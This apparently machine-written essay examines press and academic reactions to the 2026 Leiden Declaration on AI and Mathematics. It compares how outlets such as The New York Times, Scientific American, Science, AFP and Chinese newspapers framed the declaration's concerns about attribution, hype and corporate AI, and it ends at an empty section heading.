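# How the press and the academic world received the 2026 Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics

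## What the Leiden Declaration says and how it was released

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) is a public statement about the effects of artificial intelligence on mathematical research. Sixteen researchers, including mathematicians, computer scientists, a historian and an anthropologist, published it on 2 June 2026. They name five values of mathematics that they believe AI threatens and make 23 recommendations to mathematicians, mathematical organisations, research funders and governments. The International Mathematical Union (IMU), which brings together national mathematical communities worldwide and awards the Fields Medal, endorsed the text the same day.

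Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration sparks global debate on the future of mathematics and AI* (2026) lists reports in Dutch, American, Indian, Irish and Chinese outlets, and a supportive editorial in *Nature*. Some scientists objected that researchers should embrace AI for the opportunities it creates, while others thought the Declaration did not go far enough.

The AI in question is mostly of two kinds. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which a person then has to check. Other systems help with formalization, which means writing a proof in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step.

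### From workshop to text

The idea for the declaration started in a pub, according to Jim Portegies, the Eindhoven University of Technology researcher who later steered the drafting. In *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*, an article on the university's news site, Cursor, Portegies recalls that Ursula Martin of Oxford, Michael Harris of Columbia and Rodrigo Ochigame of Leiden were at a conference in Cambridge at the time. They decided to organise a workshop at the next conference all three would attend, and to draft a document there with the wider community.

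That conference, "Mechanization and Mathematical Research", ran from 15 to 19 September 2025 at the Lorentz Center, a venue for scientific workshops at Leiden University. About 60 people from 10 countries attended, including mathematicians, philosophers, historians and social scientists. The Lorentz Center's *Mechanization and Mathematical Research* explains that the organisers wanted debate more than technical talks and hoped that mathematicians would take a deliberate part in shaping the future of their field. Participants wrote questions on post-it notes, which the organisers grouped into topics for each day's breakout rooms.

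The participants did not end up agreeing. In the Lorentz Center's *Interview with Rodrigo Ochigame*, Ochigame, an anthropologist and historian of science, says that some were eager for computers to take over the tedious parts of writing proofs, while others thought those parts held much of the craft's creativity. Harris describes similar differences among the Declaration's authors in Harris's newsletter, Silicon Reckoner (2026). Their relations to AI were "extremely varied", they argued at length about the scope of the text, and the work took longer than Harris had expected. Portegies looked for as much overlap between their views as possible, which probably explains why the Declaration does not call for a ban on AI in mathematics or predict how good at mathematics AI will become.

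Harris (2026) reports in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that 16 participants began drafting the declaration at the end of the workshop week and finished eight months later. Other mathematicians commented on an early draft. The working group consisted of Portegies, Martin, Harris, Ochigame, Jarod Alper, Michael Barany, Alain Chavarri Villarello, Sander Dahmen, Walter Dean, Karthik Ganapathy, David Holmes, Mateja Jamnik, Steven Kelk, Bryna Kra, Bartosz Naskręcki and Johannes Schmitt. The 16 members came from 15 universities in Europe and the United States.

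### Five values and five threats

The working group sets a threat against each value in the Declaration:

1. Proof gives mathematics its certainty, and it also shows why a result is true. AI tools can produce arguments that look like proofs and are wrong, and reviewers have trouble telling the difference. Formalization does not remove the problem, because somebody still has to make sure that the definitions in the computer code match what mathematicians mean by them.
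2. Results belong to particular authors, who take the credit and answer for mistakes. Models that companies have trained on published mathematics often fail to cite the work they draw on. Developers also obtained much of their training data by exploiting licences that nobody wrote with AI in mind, or by violating copyright.
3. Anyone should in principle be able to check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment. Here the threat concerns incentives. Hiring, funding and recognition may come to reward the use of AI for its own sake, at the expense of researchers who lack access to it or who refuse to use the products of companies whose values they reject.
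4. Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance. Press releases and blog posts, often with no research paper behind them, win publicity for a result before that judgement can take place. They tend to exaggerate the part of the machine and to play down the people whose work made it possible.
5. Mathematicians choose their own questions, and in pursuing them they build up understanding as well as results. Technology companies may pull research towards whatever suits automation. With university budgets under pressure, researchers may also accept partnerships on unequal terms.

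The match is loosest for incentives, because independent verification is about whether a reader can check a proof and the corresponding threat is about careers. Only the dependence on privately controlled tools connects them. The working group adds that students and early-career mathematicians are harmed most. It also raises concerns from well outside mathematics (warfare, mass surveillance, political disruption, environmental damage) and warns that mathematicians who fail to act risk becoming complicit.

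### The recommendations

Eleven recommendations are for individual mathematicians, and most concern ordinary publication practices. Authors should disclose in each paper which tools and computing resources they used. They should make reviewing easier with complete references and, where feasible, formal proofs, and they should follow the principles of open science. Credit and responsibility should stay with humans. Since AI tools are poor at attribution, authors should look for the sources of an idea themselves and say so in the paper when they cannot find them. The working group also wants mathematicians to support serious science journalism, keep up with the technology and welcome people from other disciplines. The two remaining recommendations, which are more demanding, are that mathematicians consider whether to use a given tool at all, even if doing without it delays a result, and that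 they weigh the ethical consequences of their research and "if necessary withdraw from harmful work".

Eight more recommendations are for mathematical organisations and not-for-profit funders. The working group wants them to build expertise, lead on rules for publishing and reviewing, and hold AI-assisted results to standards that fit the risks, for example by requiring a human description of the central argument. It also asks them to support public laboratories independent of industry, provide legal help for researchers who work with companies, and consider the Declaration's values when funding such projects.

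The press later took up two clauses from this part. The first, on authors' rights, is that "material should not be used as training data without consent". In the same sentence, the working group asks for publishing agreements that let authors opt out, which is weaker protection because an opt-out normally leaves a work open to use until its author objects. The Declaration does not settle which standard should prevail. The second clause, on where results should appear, is that press releases and blog posts can play a useful supporting role, "but they cannot replace peer-review or community scrutiny". Both clauses are advice to learned societies and funders, who would have to press publishers and companies to comply.

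The declaration makes four recommendations to policymakers: strengthen legal protection for authors, regulate the AI industry, pay for public computing infrastructure, and "Don't believe the hype". Under the last heading, the working group says the technology industry has a strong commercial incentive to overstate what its products can do. It advises officials to consult experts, including mathematicians, instead of relying on press releases or popular reporting. The working group does not deny that AI can produce real mathematics.

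The part on commercial AI has no numbered recommendations. The working group explains that mathematicians have a recognized voice in universities and public policy, but not in corporate decisions. Most of the part explains why companies care about mathematics. Mathematical feats make good advertising. Formalized proofs also make good training material, because a computer can check them without human help, which gives developers a practically unlimited supply of feedback. Developers also often assume that skill at proving theorems will carry over to reasoning in general.

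The working group asks that collaborations between mathematicians and industry meet, at minimum, the standards that mathematicians expect of their colleagues. It also asks that these collaborations respect the freedom of employees and contributors to speak openly about company policies. It does not demand that companies publish their models or stop any line of work.

### The unit distance result

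On 20 May 2026, thirteen days before the Declaration appeared, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous 1946 guess by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The announcement gave journalists a timely reason to cover the Declaration.

The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can lie exactly one unit apart among $n$ points in the plane. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős did better by rescaling the grid so that many more of its distances equal one, which gives about $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $C$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that the exponent always approaches 1. Mathematicians could prove only that it never exceeds 4/3, a bound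 from 1984.

OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number, for infinitely many values of $n$. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that the exponent can be 1.014114 (Senger, 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*). The gain is small, but it refutes Erdős's conjecture because $\delta$ does not shrink as $n$ grows. The true exponent is still unknown, but it lies between Sawin's figure and 4/3.

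The method starts from Erdős's grid, whose points correspond to the Gaussian integers. These are the numbers $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. Two points are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1, so the aim is to find a number system with many elements with that absolute value. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with a sequence of larger and larger number systems, each of which forms a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions. Cutting out a bounded region of the lattice and projecting it onto the plane gives the points. This works only if the lattices do not become too sparse as the dimension rises, and number theorists already knew how to build number systems with that property.

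Nine mathematicians checked the argument and simplified it. In their companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) trace its crucial ideas, "at least in retrospect", to earlier work by several groups of number theorists. They consider the step of letting the number systems grow without limit to be new. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that OpenAI had solicited the companion paper. *Beyond the Library* (2026) later presented a computer-checked version of the proof in 14,831 lines of Lean, which takes two older theorems as given.

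In the press release for the Declaration, Ochigame cites this result as a cause of "deep worries" about closed access, missing attribution, and secrecy over methods and the resources used. The complaint about access is justified, since the model was internal and outsiders could not run it. The record on attribution is mixed, as the companion paper credits the earlier work, but people had to trace it. OpenAI released the proof and the companion paper with its announcement, so anyone with the training could check the result without access to the model.

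The working group had been drafting the Declaration since the previous autumn, and the text does not mention OpenAI or Erdős, though the timing of its release could make it look like a reply to OpenAI. Harris later called coverage that tied the motive to the Erdős result a misrepresentation, in the Silicon Reckoner post *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*.

### The release on 2 June

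The organisers released the text under an embargo, so journalists who saw it early could not publish it until an agreed time. According to Silicon Reckoner, Leiden University could publish at 10 a.m. and everyone else at noon, Leiden time. *The New York Times*, *Scientific American* and *Science* all published articles that day.

Journalists also had a press release, which Harris reproduced in full. It covers the five threats and nine of the 11 recommendations to individuals, leaving out the ones on reviewing and on welcoming newcomers. It also omits the phrase "Don't believe the hype" and the clause on consent for training data, so a reporter who used either had read the Declaration itself or someone else's report of it. In places the release goes beyond the Declaration. For example, it presents public alternatives to commercial technology as a way to keep power out of private hands, a reason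 the Declaration does not give.

The release included quotations from well-known supporters. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist and director of the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics, praised the Declaration and said, "I am pondering my mathematical ideas without use of AI". Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formalization, called it a well-thought-through response and remarked on technology companies' sudden interest in mathematics. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University, a central contributor to Lean, was more reserved and recommended it as a framework for deciding "how, when, and whether to engage with the new technologies". Steven Strogatz of Cornell and Leslie Ann Goldberg of Oxford also supplied statements. A statement by Robbert Dijkgraaf, a physicist and former Dutch education minister, is not in the release but appears in full in Leiden University's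 later round-up.

Some of these people had closer ties to the project than a reader of the news would guess. DMANET's *Workshop* (2025), an announcement on an academic mailing list, names Avigad and Buzzard as confirmed participants in the Leiden workshop, and Dijkgraaf moderated the closing session of its public symposium. Their support appears to have been sincere, but it did not come from outsiders.

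Many outlets used the press material with few changes. The Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, a British learned society, reprinted nearly all of the release as *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, with an extra quotation from Martin. The University of Edinburgh's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* is a shorter version that describes the authors as a group of mathematicians, although Barany, the Edinburgh member, is a historian. Every quotation from a named person in The Next Web's *The world's mathematicians just issued a formal declaration* comes from a prepared statement.

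Leiden University edited the release for its own site. Its version, *Leiden Declaration: AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, has no passage on OpenAI and says that researchers should disclose their prompts, a detail absent from the Declaration. The two versions also quote different IMU officials, so a journalist could come away thinking the union was alarmed or measured, depending on which one they read. The general release quotes Ilka Agricola, chair of the union's Committee on Publishing, who sees "a total mess where science itself is under attack". Leiden's version quotes Ulrike Tillmann, the IMU's vice president, who speaks of "new and exciting opportunities" as well as open questions, and says that mathematics should always remain "a profoundly human endeavour".

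The formal endorsement is closer to Tillmann's tone. Christoph Sorger, the IMU's secretary general, sent it to the member organisations on 2 June in a short circular, *The IMU endorses the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), and explained the reasons in an editorial in *IMU News 137* (Sorger, 2026). Sorger calls the Declaration "timely, serious and balanced" but does not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence of it. Sorger worries most about unequal access to AI tools and about fields becoming fashionable merely because AI works well in them. Sorger is more relaxed than the Declaration about partnerships with industry, thinking it unrealistic to expect every useful partnership to meet academic standards of openness. The editorial's summary of the recommendations to organisations and policymakers also leaves out the call to regulate the AI industry.

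An endorsement of this kind is different from a signature. Only individuals can sign the Declaration, which they do on its website. The Leiden Declaration's *About this website* explains that the administrators list statements from institutions and quoted supporters separately and do not count them as signatures. VU Amsterdam's *Declaration on AI and Math* (2026) reports that more than two thousand scientists had signed within a week.

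## Same-day reports in the New York Times, Scientific American and Science

*Scientific American*, *The New York Times* and *Science* all reported on the Declaration on 2 June, but with quite different emphases. Leila Sloman, a writer with a doctorate in mathematics, wrote mainly about rules for research in *Scientific American*. Siobhan Roberts gave more space to the power of AI companies in *The New York Times*. *Science* described mathematicians as asking for help, a description that at least one of the Declaration's authors resented.

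### Rules for research in Scientific American

In Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, Sloman begins with the shock many mathematicians felt in May, when OpenAI announced that AI had "solved" the unit distance problem. "Solved" is too strong, since nobody yet knows the true maximum. The slip is small but awkward, because the working group counts simplified reporting of AI results among the threats to mathematics.

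Sloman then names three prescriptions as among the most important: disclosure of AI use, peer review for all papers, and more equal conditions for universities and companies, for example through legal help and public funding. Sloman's point about disclosure matches the Declaration, but the one about peer review is stricter than the original, which accepts blog posts and press releases as a supplement to journals. The working group also does not object to preprints, the papers mathematicians post online before journals review them. Sloman cites arXiv, the site that hosts most of them, as an example of the openness that mathematicians value.

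The "level playing field" is Sloman's own grouping of the recommendations on legal help, independent laboratories and public computing. The grouping makes sense because they would all strengthen the position of academics who now depend on companies for tools or money.

The headline is a poorer guide to the text, because readers who see "rein in AI use" will expect mathematicians to be demanding less AI in mathematics. But the working group writes in the preamble to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* that mathematicians "have a choice about whether and how" to adopt AI. Only the recommendation on choosing tools directly concerns how much AI a mathematician uses, and in it the group asks people to think about the choice without telling them what to decide. In the recommendations on disclosure, attribution and responsibility, the group assumes that many will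 go on using AI.

The subheading, about rules to stop AI from "overpowering humans in math", is less accurate. The working group is mostly worried about how people and companies train and advertise AI, and how universities might reward its use. The magazine used even stronger language in September in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026), which reported on a separate declaration by Fields medallists.

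Sloman's article is more measured than its headline. Ilka Agricola of the IMU says that AI "can be extremely useful and helpful" when people use it responsibly, but that this benefit is "kind of getting small compared to the huge mess around it". Agricola had made the same two points more harshly in the press release. Speaking to Sloman, Agricola no longer describes science as under attack, and says the Declaration is useful as a starting point for mathematicians' discussions and decisions. Sloman describes the mess in practical terms, reporting that journal editors receive more AI proofs than they can vet and that language models repeat human ideas, often without attribution.

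### The AlphaProof example

Jim Portegies gives the article's only concrete example of company secrecy. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but the methods didn't appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later. Portegies contrasts this with the usual practice in mathematics, where almost anyone can read and build on new work, and says that with AI proofs "we retreat behind closed doors".

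The dates support Portegies. The competition was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and DeepMind announced the result in July 2024. *Nature* published the paper on 12 November 2025, as Zhang (2025) reported in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. According to Zhang, the team had automatically translated about 80 million mathematical statements into formal language. AlphaProof then learned to prove them by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for success. Together with AlphaGeometry, DeepMind's geometry system, it solved four of the Olympiad's six problems, enough for a silver medal.

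This is a fair example of delay, though not of permanent secrecy. Fifteen months is less damning than it sounds, because mathematics journals often take a year or more over a paper. The preprint is a better comparison, since a mathematician would normally post one around the time of announcing a result. AlphaProof's proofs are formal, so checking them takes no knowledge of how the system found them. But outsiders had to wait for DeepMind's full account of the method, and without it they could not judge how far the result reflected the system's general ability or try to build something similar.

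### Consent and the difficulty of drafting

In Sloman's article, Rodrigo Ochigame describes the drafting as "long" and "arduous", with "so much debate for such a short text". The finished declaration has 11 pages. Sloman also reports that its authors modelled it on earlier statements about open science and data management. These precedents make it look less like an emergency response to AI.

Ochigame also says the most crucial part of the Declaration is what Sloman describes as the call for commercial AI companies to adhere to its principles. Ochigame says that mathematicians who never meant to contribute to AI development are seeing companies use their work for it "without their consent". The Declaration's clause on consent supports this complaint, but Sloman's description makes the demand on companies sound broader than it is. The request to industry covers only collaborations with mathematicians,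 so it doesn't apply to a company that trains a model on published papers without working with any mathematician.

Sloman reports the call to regulate the AI industry but does not mention warfare, mass surveillance, environmental damage or the advice to withdraw from harmful work. A mathematician with no interest in AI might find these parts of the Declaration the hardest to ignore, since they concern the uses of mathematics in general. Without them, the Declaration looks more like a professional code of conduct than it is.

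### Company power in The New York Times

Roberts's report was headlined "As A.I. Makes Strides in Mathematics, Mathematicians Urge Caution". A New Savanna blog post from the same day, *Mathematicians are concerned that exploitation by the AI industry threatens the long-term* (2026), reproduces long passages from it. "Urge caution" is closer to the Declaration than "rein in", because people can be cautious and still use AI. But it is rather mild for a document that calls for regulation and for mathematicians to withdraw from harmful work if necessary.

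In these passages, Roberts begins with the Declaration's 16 authors and calls them all mathematicians, although Ochigame is an anthropologist and historian, as Roberts notes further down. Ursula Martin, another author, says the aim is to "frame the conversation about future directions". Roberts then turns to the OpenAI proof and explains that the conjecture is one of about 1,200 problems that Erdős posed, some of them of narrow interest and others influential. Before reporting any complaint about the company, Roberts quotes Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, who calls the proof really impressive and says, "I would accept it for any journal without hesitation".

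Roberts finds the Declaration most pointed on whether AI companies have the interests of mathematics in mind. The Declaration names no companies, so Roberts helps readers who wonder which ones it refers to by naming OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the start-ups Harmonic, Math, Inc. and Axiom Math.

Roberts quotes a warning that researchers may favour questions for their "amenability to A.I. methods and models", but the published Declaration says "amenability to automated mathematics", and the rest of the sentence also differs. Roberts probably worked from an earlier draft. The meaning is nearly the same, except that the published version contrasts this way of choosing questions with "expert judgment of their deeper significance", which makes it clearer who ought to choose. Roberts also presents the disadvantage to researchers without AI as a result of company involvement, while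 the working group attributes it more directly to changes in hiring, funding and recognition, which universities and funders control.

Ochigame thinks the OpenAI proof illustrates why mathematicians need a collective reckoning. Ochigame tells Roberts that the company released a "flashy promotional video" but disclosed nothing about its methods, the prompts people wrote, the training data or the computing resources. Martin adds that OpenAI put a great deal of resources into Erdős problems and "got lucky with this one". "We are not told about the model's failures", Martin says.

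Of the two points, Martin's is the stronger criticism of what the announcement showed about AI. A correct proof is correct however the model found it, but a single success is weak evidence of a model's reliability unless one also knows how many problems it attempted and what each attempt cost. Calling the model "lucky" may be unfair, but nobody outside the company could tell without those figures. Martin calls what the technology can do "absolutely extraordinary" but objects to "the framing" and "the behaviors around it".

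### "Control of the narrative"

Michael Harris is more openly combative and sees the Declaration as a way to "recover control of the narrative" about the values and goals of mathematics from the AI industry. Harris thinks the industry's media campaign misrepresents the profession, though not intentionally, by promoting the belief that AI companies can transform mathematics. Harris contrasts this with values such as openness, honesty and giving due credit, and describes mathematics as one of the few successful gift economies, in which people share their work instead of selling it.

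Harris offers this view as his own ("from my perspective"), and the Declaration has 16 authors. His view has some support in the text, where the working group criticises publicity that comes before evaluation and asks mathematicians to explain AI-assisted results to the public. But most of the recommendations concern matters such as citation, reviewing and funding, which would need attention even if the companies did no advertising. Treating Harris's remark as the purpose of the whole Declaration would make it look more like a public relations campaign than it is.

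The coverage did little for Harris's aim. In Silicon Reckoner, Harris writes that the authors had collected reports in ten languages and that nearly all those mentioning the Erdős result put it ahead of the Declaration. Harris objects that casual readers will take one as a response to the other. The authors discussed the release date for more than a month before settling on 2 June, and none of them knew in advance what OpenAI would publish.

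That is good evidence that OpenAI's proof did not prompt the Declaration. It is weaker grounds for criticizing journalists who linked the two, because Ochigame linked them both in the press release and in the interview with Roberts. Reporters are likely to lead with an example that an author gives them two weeks after the event. Sloman's article does correct the impression by dating the drafting to the previous autumn, but only after the opening.

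Harris exempts Roberts from the criticism, largely because Roberts asked whether people might see the Declaration as mathematicians "circling the wagons in order to save an outdated profession". Ochigame replied that no technology would ever make mathematics obsolete, because its most precious aspects "cannot ever be automated". Ochigame fears that a handful of corporations will use their wealth to impose an impoverished view of mathematics and end up destroying the institutions that allow it to flourish, and sees nothing futile in resisting that.

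The reply answers the charge of self-interest better than the charge of futility. Ochigame shows that someone can object to the companies without fearing for their job. But justified resistance can still fail, and how much influence mathematicians have over the companies is a real difficulty, as the working group admits in the part on commercial AI. Ochigame also claims that some aspects of mathematics can never be automated. The Declaration makes no such prediction, and its case does not need one, because questions of credit, access and consent would matter just as much, perhaps more, if AI could do everything mathematicians do.

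The newspaper's podcast, *Hard Fork*, was gloomier three days later. A host called the Declaration "a very worried document", and the guest, Kevin Hartnett, who had written a book about Lean, spoke of a "massive exogenous force" shaking a community that had governed itself for centuries. Harris, who quotes the exchange with some exasperation, thinks that force is the money behind the AI companies.

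### Science and the "public cry for help"

*Science* called the Declaration a "public cry for help", the phrase that annoyed Harris most. Harris rejected the description in the subtitle of the Silicon Reckoner post, and argues that such language insults the authors and, worse, neutralises the Declaration by turning a criticism of the industry into evidence of distress. Harris says the emotions behind the text are outrage, disgust and indignation, "at least for some of the authors".

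The phrase has some justification, because the anxiety did not start with journalists. The working group asks governments for help and writes of an "urgent need" for a response. The tone of the press release was even more alarmed, with a headline that called for urgent action and a statement from Agricola that mathematics "as we know and love it is at stake".

However, it is misleading as a description of the whole document. Only four of the 23 recommendations are for policymakers. Most of the Declaration advises mathematicians on what they can do themselves. In the preamble, the working group calls on them to exercise their responsibility for the future of their discipline.

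### From Science into Chinese

The phrase soon reached Chinese readers. On 4 June, Beijing Daily carried *16位数学家发布《宣言》* (2026), an article Li Muzi had written for *China Science Daily*, with *Science* as the cited source. Li writes that the mathematicians have turned their unease into a public plea for help and an appeal. The added "appeal" softens the phrase a little, but the full headline, which translates as "16 mathematicians issue a 'Declaration': beware of AI", is a blunter warning than the headlines in *The New York Times* and *Scientific American*. It is also hard to reconcile with a text that leaves the use of AI to the individual.

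Li's article is mainly about a conflict of values. It describes mathematics as resting on creativity, understanding, collaboration and the pure pursuit of knowledge, which often clash with the motives behind AI development. Harris puts this most sharply, saying that the technology industry follows a commercial logic that runs counter to the values of mathematics. The working group is less purist. It lists the wish to solve practical and societal problems among the reasons for doing mathematics, and it offers advice on how to collaborate with companies.

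Beijing Daily reports several of the Declaration's concerns: that weak AI-generated papers may overwhelm peer review, that researchers who don't want to rely on AI may be at a disadvantage, and that mathematical work may end up in military and surveillance systems. Sloman's article doesn't mention the last of these. Li also explains that AI developers like mathematics because it offers problems with measurable answers and an almost unlimited supply of training examples.

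However, Li mentions only principles for the use of AI and leaves out the specific recommendations, including those on disclosure, attribution and consent for training data. Li also writes, mistakenly, that organisations as well as individuals can sign. Li describes OpenAI's model as having solved the conjecture independently and doesn't mention the earlier research behind its ideas. The article ends with an executive order by President Trump that gives federal officials early access to unreleased AI models so that agencies can prepare for security threats, but it doesn't mention that the working group wants governments to regulate AI companies.

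The Chinese portal NetEase ran a quieter headline, which Leiden University gives in English as "16 mathematicians draft the Leiden Declaration, warning that AI challenges trust in mathematical research". This fits the declaration better than "beware of AI" because it gives the correct number of authors and names a specific concern, the reliability of published results, which comes first in the working group's list of threats. It leaves out the criticism of companies.

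### Who got to comment

Sloman quotes Portegies and Ochigame, who helped write the Declaration, and Agricola, who had already praised it in the press release. Roberts interviewed Harris, Martin and Ochigame about the Declaration, which all three helped write. Roberts also quotes Tsimerman, who did not help write it, but that comment is about OpenAI's proof. Li quotes only Harris.

Relying on the authors was understandable on the day of release, when few others had read the text, but it left gaps. In Sloman's article, nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind responds to the charge of secrecy, and no mathematician explains why they welcome commercial AI. Roberts partly made up for this by putting a sceptic's question to the authors, which tested their reasoning but could not show readers how much mathematicians disagreed with one another.

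A later Chinese report included a wider range of voices. For *AI引发数学家集体“抗议”，人类数学家护城河在哪里？* ("AI Prompts Collective 'Protest' by Mathematicians: Where Is the Human Mathematician's Moat?"), published in the newspaper *Wenhui Bao*, Wu (2026) interviewed academics at Fudan University, East China Normal University and the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics. Wu raises an unkind comparison with workers who smashed machines at the start of the Industrial Revolution, but rejects it because the mathematicians oppose the misuse of AI. In Wu's reading, they object to a flood of poor papers, and to companies that train AI on mathematical work and then use it to gain a monopoly, making it harder for everyone else to enter research.

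This is closer to the Declaration than the headline suggests, though some details are out of date. On 16 June Wu reported more than 600 supporters, but Harris had already counted over 2,100 signatures by 11 June. The interviews also shift the focus to teaching, which the working group mentions only in passing. Several teachers complain that students use AI for homework, modelling contests and dissertations. Wang Yanhua, a mathematics professor at the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, still has students write out calculations by hand because the practice trains their reasoning. Wang also sees mathematicians as the last "goalkeepers", who will have to check and explain AI's proofs. None of the academics Wu quotes argues against the Declaration, and nobody from an AI company comments.

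## The AFP wire story, Futurism and the phrase "don't believe the hype"

Agence France-Presse (AFP), a French news agency, also covered the Declaration on 2 June. Newspapers and websites in many countries reprint AFP's stories, often word for word, so a single headline can spread widely. AFP's headline was "Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities". The phrase comes from the Declaration, where it introduces advice to governments about whom to consult. As other writers reworked the story, they turned the phrase into a verdict on whether AI can do mathematics, though the working group gives no such verdict.

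### Advice about evidence

"Don't believe the hype" is the title of one of the four recommendations to policymakers in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. Under it, the working group tells officials to consult experts instead of press releases or popular reporting, because the industry has a commercial incentive to overstate what its products can do. The other three titles are much drier ("Invest in public computational infrastructure", for example), so it is no surprise that a news agency picked this one.

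An official who followed the advice and asked a few number theorists could still conclude that a model had done something remarkable. The working group allows for that conclusion. It writes in the preamble that recent AI technologies "may already have initiated a significant chapter" in the history of mathematics. It also asks professional organisations to prepare in case someone claims a major result by "unconventional means".

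The declaration's complaints about publicity could also apply to correct results. One is that companies use particular mathematical tasks to measure how well their products reason in general, and a company could do that while announcing a correct proof.

Some early accounts stayed close to the original. The Next Web quoted the phrase as a recommendation to policymakers, together with the sentence about commercial incentives. The London Mathematical Society, in a notice also titled *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, left out the phrase but kept the advice, which it described as "the use of expert advice in assessing claims about AI systems".

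### What AFP did with the phrase

AFP's headline doesn't indicate that the advice is for governments, but the story's second paragraph, as the Jamaica Observer printed it, reports that over 150 professors warned "governments especially" not to believe the hype about "systems' maths abilities".

AFP's words "maths abilities" matter more than the missing audience, because they direct readers' doubt at the models' mathematics. The working group writes only of the "capabilities" of the industry's products, and it objects to what companies infer from a model's results on mathematical tasks. A model may well have solved the problem, but that does not show that it can reason reliably about medicine or law.

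A careful reader could correct the impression, since AFP later quotes the complaint about "general reasoning capacities". But AFP never reports the advice to consult experts, so readers who learn to distrust the companies aren't told whom to ask instead. The omission is a little ironic because the recommendation warns officials about popular reporting.

AFP also writes that the Declaration follows "alleged solutions to thorny open questions". "Alleged" is too cautious here, though such caution is normal in journalism. Nine mathematicians had already checked OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, and Ochigame calls it a disproof without qualification in the authors' press release, which Silicon Reckoner (2026) reproduced. Under a headline about hype, "alleged" suggests that the mathematicians doubted the proof.

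Two of AFP's quotations differ from the Declaration's published text, though neither difference changes the meaning much. AFP quotes "commercial products" as "commercial models" and omits "to the best of your abilities" from the advice on ethics without marking the cut. AFP may have worked from an earlier draft, as Roberts probably did for *The New York Times*.

The rest of the AFP story describes all five threats and mentions warfare, surveillance and environmental damage. It also reports the advice to withdraw from harmful work if necessary, which Sloman had left out.

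AFP conveys what worries the mathematicians but says little about their other recommendations. It does not mention disclosure of AI use, consent for training data or regulation of the industry. Its opening sentence says the signatories are asking their discipline to "resist beating the drum" for AI developers, which fairly summarizes the mood but is not one of the 23 recommendations.

### Harris on investors and Terence Tao

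Michael Harris gave AFP an economic explanation for the hype. He described a "competition to the death" among the main AI laboratories, which he said were using mathematics to attract investment so that each "will be left standing".

AFP puts this remark next to the news that Anthropic and SpaceX, the parent company of Elon Musk's xAI, had moved closer in the preceding days to listing their shares. AFP believed that OpenAI was not far behind. A company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to want good publicity, which makes Harris's explanation more plausible. But this does not show that investors care about theorems, or that a company announced any particular result to please them, and AFP quotes no investor or AI company on either point.

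The explanation also goes further than the Declaration, which does not mention investors or share sales. Its closest passages are a remark that companies release results "on market timelines" and a discussion of the use of mathematics in advertising. AFP attributes the remark about investment to Harris, but is less careful when it writes, without attribution, that companies "are scrambling to paint AI models in a glowing light".

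Harris returned to the theme in Silicon Reckoner in mid-June, after SpaceX had listed on Nasdaq at more than 40 times its annual sales and gained 19% in one day. Harris argued that the AI industry would keep disrupting mathematics as long as doing so helped raise market value.

AFP then discusses Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles. A week earlier, OpenAI had posted a video in which Tao praised its products' potential to support research. Harris called Tao "a very generous person" but thought it was "not healthy" to keep turning to one mathematician as "the voice through which mathematics speaks".

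This criticizes the people who keep asking Tao, presumably journalists as well as companies. Tao was on the Declaration's side, though readers could think otherwise because the criticism comes straight after the description of the video. In a column for Columbia University on 11 June, Harris named Tao and Peter Scholze as prominent mathematicians who had endorsed the text. According to the Leiden Declaration website, Tao also presented it in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July.

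Harris's own advice is hard to follow, since even he uses Tao's reputation in his column to show the strength of support for the Declaration. Tao's position is also a good test of the "hype" framing, because he would be an odd person to endorse a denial that AI is useful in mathematics.

### The reprints, and the Straits Times

The *Jamaica Observer* published the story on 2 June in its international section. The Malaysian newspaper *The Star* ran it under the headline "Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities", with only small changes for house style. *The Star*'s editors used the paragraph on false proofs and missing credit as the photo caption, so even readers who looked only at the picture would have seen two of the Declaration's more specific concerns.

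Phys.org, a science news site, also carried the story on 2 June. Leiden University includes the Phys.org version in its list of international coverage without mentioning AFP. The coverage in all three outlets originated with AFP, so it shows how far the agency's story spread but does not provide three independent readings of the Declaration.

The origin of the report in Singapore's *Straits Times* is less certain. In Silicon Reckoner, Harris lists the newspaper with Phys.org and the technology site Cybernews among the outlets that cited "Don't believe the hype". The report could be a reprint of AFP's story or a syndicated copy of Roberts's *New York Times* report, which also contains the phrase. The *Times* passage is among the extracts in highplainsdem (2026), *As A.I. Makes Strides in Mathematics, Mathematicians Urge Caution*, posted to the American discussion forum Democratic Underground.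 A *Straits Times* reporter could equally have taken the phrase from the Declaration.

### Futurism's "rebuke"

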